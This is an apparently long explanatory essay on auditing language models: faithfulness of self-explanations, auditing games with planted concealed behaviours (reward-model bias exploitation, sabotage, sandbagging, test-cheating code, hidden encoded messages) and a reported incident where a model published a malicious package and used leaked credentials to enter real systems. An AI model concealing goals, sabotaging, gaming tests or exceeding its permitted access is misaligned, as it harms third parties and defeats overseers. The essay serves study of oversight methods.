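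### Explanations from ordinary models

Asking models to explain their decisions works so well when the explanations are true that an overseer needs to know how often they are. Pando can't be used to measure this, because its creators chose which models would give false explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models that nobody had trained to give true or false explanations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models made decisions much like those of the bank's model, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. Other models then predicted what they would decide in a case that differed by no more than about two details.

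Mayne and colleagues measured the share of a predictor's errors that the models' explanations removed. For example, if a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation and 85 per cent with one, the explanation has removed a quarter of its errors. The models' explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of errors.

Most of this benefit remained when the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as a Claude model's explanation in place of a GPT-5 model's. For the strongest models, self-explanations removed 30 to 36 per cent of errors, and the replacements removed 28 to 33 per cent. Different models may often decide for similar reasons, in which case the replacements could be true as well. But only the small difference between the two results is evidence that a model knows something about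 itself that an outsider does not.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An overseer who believed the explanation would have confidently predicted the wrong choice, and would have found nothing in the text to suggest the error. An internal signal might help in such cases, but this study did not test any.

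*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether ordinary models' explanations help predictors say how edits to a prompt would change more natural behaviour, and found no benefit. The result for tidy tables of facts may therefore not generalise far.

Tests like these can also go wrong because the predictor solves the problem itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts, when half of the classifier's labels were wrong. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets the predictors scored over 70 per cent without any examples or explanations, presumably because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. In those cases explanations added little, and it was hard to tell good ones from bad. Pando avoids this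 problem because its rules are arbitrary, such as buying any car that does 32 miles per gallon or less, so a predictor can't work them out from general knowledge.

### Inputs unlike the ones already tested

In Pando, the new inputs have the same form as the ten examples. Knowing a mechanism should help more when the inputs change, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly after they altered the questions in ways that should not matter, such as by translating them or adding typos.

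One of Huang and colleagues' tasks asks a model whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found where the model stores the results of comparing the price with each limit. To predict whether the model would get a new question right, they copied this part of its activations from the new question into the model while it worked on other questions that it was known to answer correctly. If the answers then came out as the known mechanism implied, they predicted that the model would get the new question right.

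On familiar questions, an ordinary probe did better than the method based on the mechanism, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.91. But when the researchers replaced the dollar signs with lira signs, the probe fell to 0.63, barely better than guessing, and so did the model's own confidence in its answer. The method based on the mechanism still reached 0.86. Across five tasks, each altered in two ways, it was the best method in eight of the ten cases.

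This is better evidence for the value of understanding than anything in Pando, because the method uses an account of how the model reaches its answer, and it beat a detector that had seemed more accurate. But it predicts only whether an answer will be right, so it would not have helped with Pando's arbitrary rules. The comparison also left out a stronger black-box method. *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* describes how to ask a model follow-up questions about its answer and train a simple predictor on the probabilities of its replies. This also predicts accurately whether the original answer was correct, and it might be just as reliable when the inputs change.

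Predicting decisions from a mechanism also requires researchers to know the mechanism already. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from abstract algebra to international law, researchers know how the model handles the multiple-choice format but little else about how it finds its answers. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's own confidence was a slightly better predictor than the method based on its mechanism.

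## Finding behaviour that a model hides

An overseer who wants to predict a model's decisions knows which decisions she is asking about. Finding behaviour that nobody has told her to look for is harder. The bank's loan model might handle almost every application correctly but approve any that mention a particular estate agent, and deny doing so when asked. She could test for this quickly, but she would first have to suspect that estate agents might affect the model's decisions.

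### Auditing games

Researchers study this problem with auditing games. One team trains a flaw into a model, and usually trains the model to deny it too. Another team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is, and reports what it thinks is wrong. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the report.

Researchers measure what a tool contributes by running the same investigation with and without it. The difference in success rate is the tool's uplift. If auditors find a flaw in 40 per cent of investigations by conversation alone, and in 55 per cent when they also have a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder's uplift is 15 percentage points. This figure can be inflated if the auditors have not questioned the model well. Zhong and colleagues built Pando to avoid this problem, which is called the elicitation confounder.

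Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Many recent studies therefore use a language model as the auditor, because it can repeatedly start the same investigation from scratch.

### A model that exploited its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large game of this kind in March 2025. The flaw they planted involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Marks's team first trained a model on text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training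 then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how four teams with different levels of access investigated the model, and three found its hidden objective. The methods included inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder. Auditors could also use user persona sampling, which means getting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

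Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Later experiments help to explain why. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a roundabout way of searching the training data for text that revealed the hidden behaviour. Another of their agents simply held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and found 7 of the 10 behaviours researchers had planted in a set of test models.

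### AuditBench

Because one model with one flaw is a small sample, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives Anthropic employees nothing but praise, and another inserts encoded messages about AI welfare into its output when the context suggests it is writing training data.

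The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training half of the models on example conversations that showed it and half on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved this way. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. For half of them, the training used confessions that another model had rewritten to reveal nothing. For the rest, it also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these models confessed less often.

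The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs.

Three of the black-box tools changed how the auditor got text from the model: prefilling, text completion and user persona sampling. With prefilling, the auditor wrote the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. With text completion, the auditor gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format. Each of the three tools also came in an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the auditor the results. Petri, an automated tester from Anthropic, supplied transcripts of conversations it had already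 held with the model.

| What the auditor had | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

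The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped most on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. Steering towards honesty scored 11 points below chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. But assisted text completion, which does not look inside the model, reached 86.6 per cent on the same models.

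The white-box tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and had the same weaker training against confession. They lowered success by an average of three to four points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

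So the success of the black-box tools also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may write something similar when asked to continue a document. This probably explains much of the success of text completion, and an overseer can't count on that method to reveal a flaw that arose in some other way.

In one case the internal evidence clearly helped. Some models argued against regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one such model, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two of the assisted black-box tools raised it to 15. The autoencoder's internal signal gave the auditor a subject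 to ask about but didn't explain the flaw, which the auditor still established by asking questions. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's staff, but assisted user persona sampling did. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how the model treated such users.

### When the auditor doesn't use good evidence

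Some tools produced clear evidence of a behaviour but did not make the auditor more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and found several reasons for it by examining what the auditor did.

The auditor often hardly used the tool it had, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's reply, it tended to use words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. The helper model overcame this by automatically trying many different prompts.

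A tool could also draw the auditor away from better methods. Auditors who read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Petri's scenarios mostly gave the model chances to commit serious sabotage, and half of these auditors tested ideas taken from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. They missed behaviour that ordinary conversation would have revealed. Steering towards honesty did harm for a similar reason, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

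Even an auditor with the right evidence may not see what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers without solving anything. Its autoencoder features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. The auditor also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described another model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

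These failures are partly due to the auditor's limited ability, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But a better auditor would also ask better questions and so get better results with chat alone, which means white-box tools might not add more than they do now.

### How far questioning can go

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of method on models that used a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word without writing it. Another obeyed instructions written in Base64, a text encoding, but would not reveal their meaning. A third tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. A small language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

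When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling worked best. With either method, the auditor discovered the gender or the coded instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. Prefilling can work because a model that refuses to reveal its secret may still complete a reply that begins "My secret is". The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in these two cases, but less. Almost no method revealed the secret word at first, though prefilling did better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

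Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box tools did less well because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret. The tools helped more on ordinary requests that required the model to use what it knew. An auditor with these tools therefore still has to find inputs on which the model uses what it is hiding. The tools mostly gave no help on the original models, before the secret training, so they were probably detecting the secret itself.

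In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested a purely behavioural audit on five versions of Claude. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were harmless. Petri ran about 2,100 conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. Bowman classified all five models correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97 per cent likely to be one and each harmless model less than 50 per cent likely.

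Petri's overall reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence did not show in the averages because even the harmless models misbehaved quite often in minor ways. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. As in AuditBench, the difficulty was in using evidence that was already available.

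But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test. A team trying to make the auditors fail built some models that hid their abilities by imitating weaker models, and others that were harmless but had suspicious habits. The auditors could not reliably tell the two kinds apart by questioning them. Linear probes detected some of the concealment but also gave false alarms. Behavioural audits thus seem able to catch a model that misbehaves openly, even if only rarely, but they are much less dependable when someone has trained the model to defeat them.

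### Planted flaws in clinical models

Questioning should work best on a model that takes a few well-defined inputs and can't recognise a test. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tried it on such models. They trained eight models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. The models used 25 facts about a patient to predict whether that person would be dead, or either dead or dependent on others, six months later. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model.

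A program added each flaw to a model's output as a function δ, so the flawed model computed f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x) for a patient x. The output is in log-odds, where zero means a risk of 50 per cent. In one copy of each model, δ was −1 for a particular group of patients, which would lower a predicted risk of 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. In another, δ was −2 times the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness after a stroke, for example, lowered the predicted risk of death. In the third, δ made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

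GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, audited every model three times. It could write short programs to query each one but could not see its weights. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 flaws out of 24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent. It missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A simple script by Liu and Yang found all 24, but they wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to expect. GPT-6 Astra also had some help, because its instructions named the kinds of problem to report.

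It also reported many other problems, averaging 10 for each run on a flawed model and 17 for each run on a clean one. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed. Most of the failures described something real but small, but 15 per cent of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. When the auditor found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the top one passed the check in only 6 of those runs. An overseer who doesn't know whether her model has a serious flaw would have to check the reports herself, though she could do this with more queries.

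Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two models, but both were clean, so the comparison measures only how well it could describe them. Its descriptions accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs when it had the weights and 94.7 per cent when it did not. The design could not have shown whether weights help to find flaws, because the program added each flaw after the model had finished its calculation and the weights contained no trace of it.

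### What planted flaws can show

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know the right answer, but a flaw that develops by accident may look different inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether uplift measured on planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

The best evidence that it may not is a result that at first seems very favourable to white-box methods. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted habits or false beliefs. They ran each model, and its version from before the planting, on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. Then they averaged the differences between the two sets of activations over the first few words and translated the result into text. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the text included "Culinary",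 though the samples were not about food. An agent that had these readings and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without the readings managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues treat this as a warning about the test models. All the training examples for a planted flaw concern the same subject, so the model can do better on them by representing that subject whatever it is reading. When the researchers removed this constant difference from three of the models, all three became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. This suggests that the models had overfitted, or adapted too closely to a narrow set of examples. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw language model into an assistant, left little or no difference that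 the method could detect. A flaw introduced during such training might be just as harmful and much harder to find with this method.

The same effect misled Cywiński and colleagues in an early draft. They had trained the secret-word model on very few examples, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well on it. For the final version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations. Minder and colleagues also recommend diluting the training data, and found that their agents usually failed once half of the data was ordinary text.

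Dilution doesn't always make a flaw harder to read, though. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight models trained on diluted data with eight matching models trained on undiluted data. Activation oracles did clearly worse on the diluted model in two pairs, clearly better in two, and about the same in four. It mattered much more whether a model had learned its habit from another model. The researchers trained new models on the outputs of models that already had a habit, and made sure the new ones showed it about as often. Oracles identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models and 16.3 per cent in the new ones. One possible reason is that the originals had learned from artificial-sounding text, which the new models never saw. The strongest results also required a copy of the model from before it learned the habit, and many real models have no suitable copy.

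Planting a flaw can also make white-box tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training often damages a model's other abilities. They retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same hidden rules, this time using pairs of better and worse answers, and this restored much of the general ability lost in the original training. The logit lens, which had done badly in Pando, tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most. It also tended to work better on models with more general knowledge among 19 from Szablewski and colleagues' study (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, and damage can make questioning less effective too. At least one of the original Pando models produced no explanation when the researchers asked for one.

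A tool's score on planted flaws therefore depends partly on how the flaws were planted, and it can overstate or understate the tool's ability. Comparing several tools on the same models only partly solves this, because their ranking may also change with the training. The most convincing result would be a tool that worked however the flaw had been produced. AuditBench tried four combinations of training methods, and no tool helped substantially on all of them.

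### Finding a flaw and finding its source

In most of these games the auditor only has to say what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder task, using a new version of Marks's model. A report that the model puts chocolate in an omelette, for example, succeeded only if it also showed that the model knew this was a recognised bias of reward models. They based the auditor agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the original game.

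Agents with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) could identify this root cause without seeing any of the training data. Typically the agent asked for a recipe, got one that contained chocolate, and applied the NLA to the response. Several of its descriptions identified the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not help. They had features for particular biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Neither tool was trained on the invented Oxford documents, but the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation and so already contained what that model had learned from them.

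Some of the researchers' choices made success more likely. They trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable, since an agent might discover the cause that way, but the success rates cannot be compared with those of earlier studies.

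The training data could also reveal the source. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them. Agents with all the training data did worse because they expected the fault to lie in the later stages and mostly searched there. The NLA improved their results. It was most useful to auditors who lacked the right data or were searching the wrong part of it.

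The successful agents found that the chocolate in the model's recipes was connected to what the model had learned about reward models. This partly explains the model's behaviour, which a list of odd recipes does not do. But even these agents lacked a mechanistic understanding, because they did not find out how the model's parts turned that knowledge into a recipe.

The agents with an NLA understood more about the cause of the model's odd behaviours, but they did not find significantly more of those behaviours than the other agents did. Knowing the cause ought to help an auditor find more of them. Someone who knows about reward-model bias could test for one known bias after another, whereas someone who has noticed only the behaviour involving chocolate has no reason to check what the model tells people about seeing a doctor. Perhaps the agents wrote their reports once they had the cause, without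 looking for its other effects.

Some decisions don't depend on the source of a behaviour. Bowman was ready to oppose the release of the saboteurs because of what they did, without knowing how they had come to do it. The source matters more to a developer who wants to repair the model. Training it to leave chocolate out of recipes might remove one behaviour and leave the other 46, while removing the Oxford documents and training again would deal with their shared source. The auditors in these games didn't have to repair anything, so the games did not test what may be the most practical use of knowing a flaw's source.

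## Explaining why a model acted as it did

Suppose the bank's loan model rejects an applicant and he asks why. The overseer can change one field of his application at a time. If only a higher credit score changes the refusal to an approval, she can tell him that his score made the difference. She could instead try to trace how the model's layers combined the score with the other fields to produce the refusal, but he would have little use for that.

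By editing the application, the overseer learns what would have happened if its contents had been different. This is much of what Grimm and Woodward require for understanding why something happened. She can learn this without knowing how the model works, just as a cook can tell that onions are making her eyes water without knowing any chemistry. But this isn't mechanistic understanding, because she learns nothing from her edits about what would happen if someone altered the model.

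An investigator needs to know about a model's internal process when several processes could have led to the same action and she would respond to each differently. For example, if a model gives a customer a false figure, its developer will want to know whether it made a mistake or was trying to mislead the customer. Looking inside the model may also help when the cause isn't in the prompt, such as faulty training data, or when nobody can rerun the situation with changes.

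### Explanation by editing prompts

In *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues automated the overseer's method. Their system, CHIVE, first runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out behaviour that seems unexpected, and writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a response shows it. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A judge model then checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation. A complete investigation costs about two dollars.

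One of these investigations examined a mistake by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A user had asked it to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero to one less than its first parameter, then adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

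The agent also tried other names:

| Names of the two parameters | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min (the original) | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Names that suggest the top and bottom of a range seem to cause the mistake, mostly when they occur together. Further edits provided evidence against other explanations. Gemma still got the range wrong 93 per cent of the time when it was given the function without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script was not the cause. When asked to look for bugs, it was wrong 43 per cent of the time, so reluctance to criticise the user's code could explain only part of the problem. Even a comment explaining each parameter reduced the error rate only to 73 per cent.

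This is a good explanation by most standards. It predicts what will happen with names nobody has tried, and it gives the user an easy remedy. It does not explain how the names have this effect, which is puzzling because Gemma usually worked through the function's arithmetic correctly before misstating the result.

Edits can also correct a model's account of its behaviour. In one case the researchers found, Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

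### Whether internal signals help to predict an edit's effect

The investigations gave the researchers thousands of edits with known effects, which they used to test interpretability tools. They turned the edits into claims, for example that if the parameters were renamed, Gemma's rate of misstating the range would change by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed the rate by no more than 15. Even the false claims were plausible, because the investigating agent had thought each one worth testing.

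Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers scored these estimates by AUROC, which measures how often a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would score 0.5, while Opus scored 0.814 on 1,294 claims about Gemma using only the conversations.

Next, the researchers also let Opus query an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder before it answered. None of them helped. When the researchers varied how many queries Opus could make and how much each one returned, the score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and the margin of error included zero every time. They even had another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better instructions and settings. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with an NLA, falling from 0.793 to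 0.654.

The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. Among 479 true claims, a judge model found only three for which the NLA's descriptions stated that one caused the other. Vaguer hints of a connection appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they mostly repeated information already available to Opus in the conversation.

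When the descriptions didn't mention a link, Opus tended to conclude that there wasn't one. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that made no difference, but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on those that made a difference.

Some individual readings were useful. One user had pasted in code that a program had reconstructed from compiled software, and Gemma wrongly explained an odd expression in it as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw only that expression. It put the chance at 25 per cent based on the conversation alone. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimisation but never reconstructed code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the explanation. Opus then raised its estimate to 72 per cent, and Gemma did make the same mistake.

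In another case the NLA was misleading. Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named one. Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt. Because xQc is a famous streamer, the NLA's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't affect Gemma's choice.

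This result looks worse for these tools than their results on planted flaws, which often show up in a model's activations as a subject unrelated to the prompt. Here the cause was already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations gave Opus little new information.

The test was limited to behaviour with a clear cause in the prompt, which is where editing works best. The researchers also let Opus read activations but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody would need an NLA for these cases, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. The researchers regard the result mainly as a bad sign for harder cases, where there is no such check. They suggest that only methods that trace a model's weights or circuits may reveal the link between cause and effect. They did not test such methods.

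### Two causes that a tool helped to find

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to one conversation that ended in Russian. Its descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each ending in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and hardly ever named another.

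The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was not English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the replies in the original language. This would have taught the model to look for faint signs of where a user came from. They searched the data and found such examples.

In their other case, a user asked the model to work out a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. It had instructions to report results accurately, and the user could not see the tool's output, so the model might have been trying to deceive the user.

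The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception only where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the model had registered the mismatch without planning to mislead anyone. They checked this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly a model's internal features affect a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the sum, influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result.

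This comes closer to mechanistic understanding than anything in the CHIVE test, and it concerns a question an overseer would care about. The attribution graphs provided most of that understanding. An NLA's creators point out that it does not show which part of an activation led to a description, or how the model combines information across its layers. An investigator could also have tested their account by giving the model a sum too hard to do without the tool. If the model then reported the tool's wrong answer, that would be good evidence that it had relied on its own arithmetic in the easier case.

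### Generating a hypothesis and testing it

NLA explanations sometimes include made-up details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then testing these with slower methods, as they did in both cases. Used this way, an NLA can be wrong quite often and still be useful if someone checks its hypotheses. The researchers think NLAs are particularly good for this because nobody has to ask them a question. An activation oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker might have answered yes because the question suggested it.

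In reply, the CHIVE researchers asked whether anyone needed an NLA to think of these hypotheses. They took four of the NLA paper's case studies and described the behaviour in each without giving the cause. They then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were trained too early to have read the NLA paper, for their five best guesses at the cause. Each model tried every case ten times, and its first three guesses included the cause in at least six of the ten attempts. For the replies in Russian, Opus 4.1 put faulty training data first in nine attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three.

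The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they mentioned. A developer with five guesses still has to find out which is right. But checking the training data for mismatched languages is not much work once someone thinks of it, so the NLA may have saved Anthropic less effort than it seems from the story. In one of the other cases, a model kept giving a wrong answer that its own working contradicted, and the researchers had suspected a wrongly labelled training example before they used the NLA.

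CHIVE predicts that a leading model could almost always get roughly the right hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the hard part is choosing between the guesses. Editing the prompt works well for testing most of them. It is much less useful for testing whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so, since no edit changes only whether the model recognises the test. A tool that examines the model's internals would be most useful there, but it would have to be reliable enough to test a hypothesis, and none of the three tools in CHIVE's experiments was.

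### A real incident and its first explanation

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find secret information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It found a fourth in August.

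The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that an employee of the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package, which did not yet exist, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. To get an account, it tried to obtain a phone number, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, and finally used a disposable email address. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security firms that examine new software, installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

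The model kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this account in September, when it published a much fuller assessment. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning by reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

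### What changed the conclusion

Most of the evidence for the new account came from running the model again. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only three, or roughly 1 per cent. It could recognise the evidence but had explained it away. For example, it noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", then decided one action later that the internet was probably simulated.

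The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of re-runs, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of re-runs, much the same as before. It gave up that route completely only when they added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of re-runs.

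In another experiment, the researchers reminded the model that it was allowed to deal only with systems named in the task. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three turns since. Once it had started on a course of action, its own recent activity seemed to keep it going.

These experiments explain the model's behaviour the way renaming the parameters explains Gemma's mistake. They show that moderate evidence of realism affected what the model wrote much more than what it did. They do not show whether it was sincere when it called the internet a simulation, so the researchers looked for signs of doubt in its activations.

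One of their tools, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. Words such as "perhaps" and "probably" scored highly at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar sentences. They also applied an NLA to 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment a simulation. For 44 of these, its descriptions said that something was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt.

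Anthropic considers these readings inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model had doubts it did not express. I give the second reading even less weight, because the model was dealing with live websites and its activations would carry information from them. An NLA that describes a payment page as real may be describing the page rather than anything the model had concluded about it.

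The NLA also described only a few of the model's answers to follow-up questions (103 of 2,430) as rationalisations. Anthropic notes that the NLA could describe a model as "building a justification for continuing" when the model is sincerely writing out its reasons for continuing.

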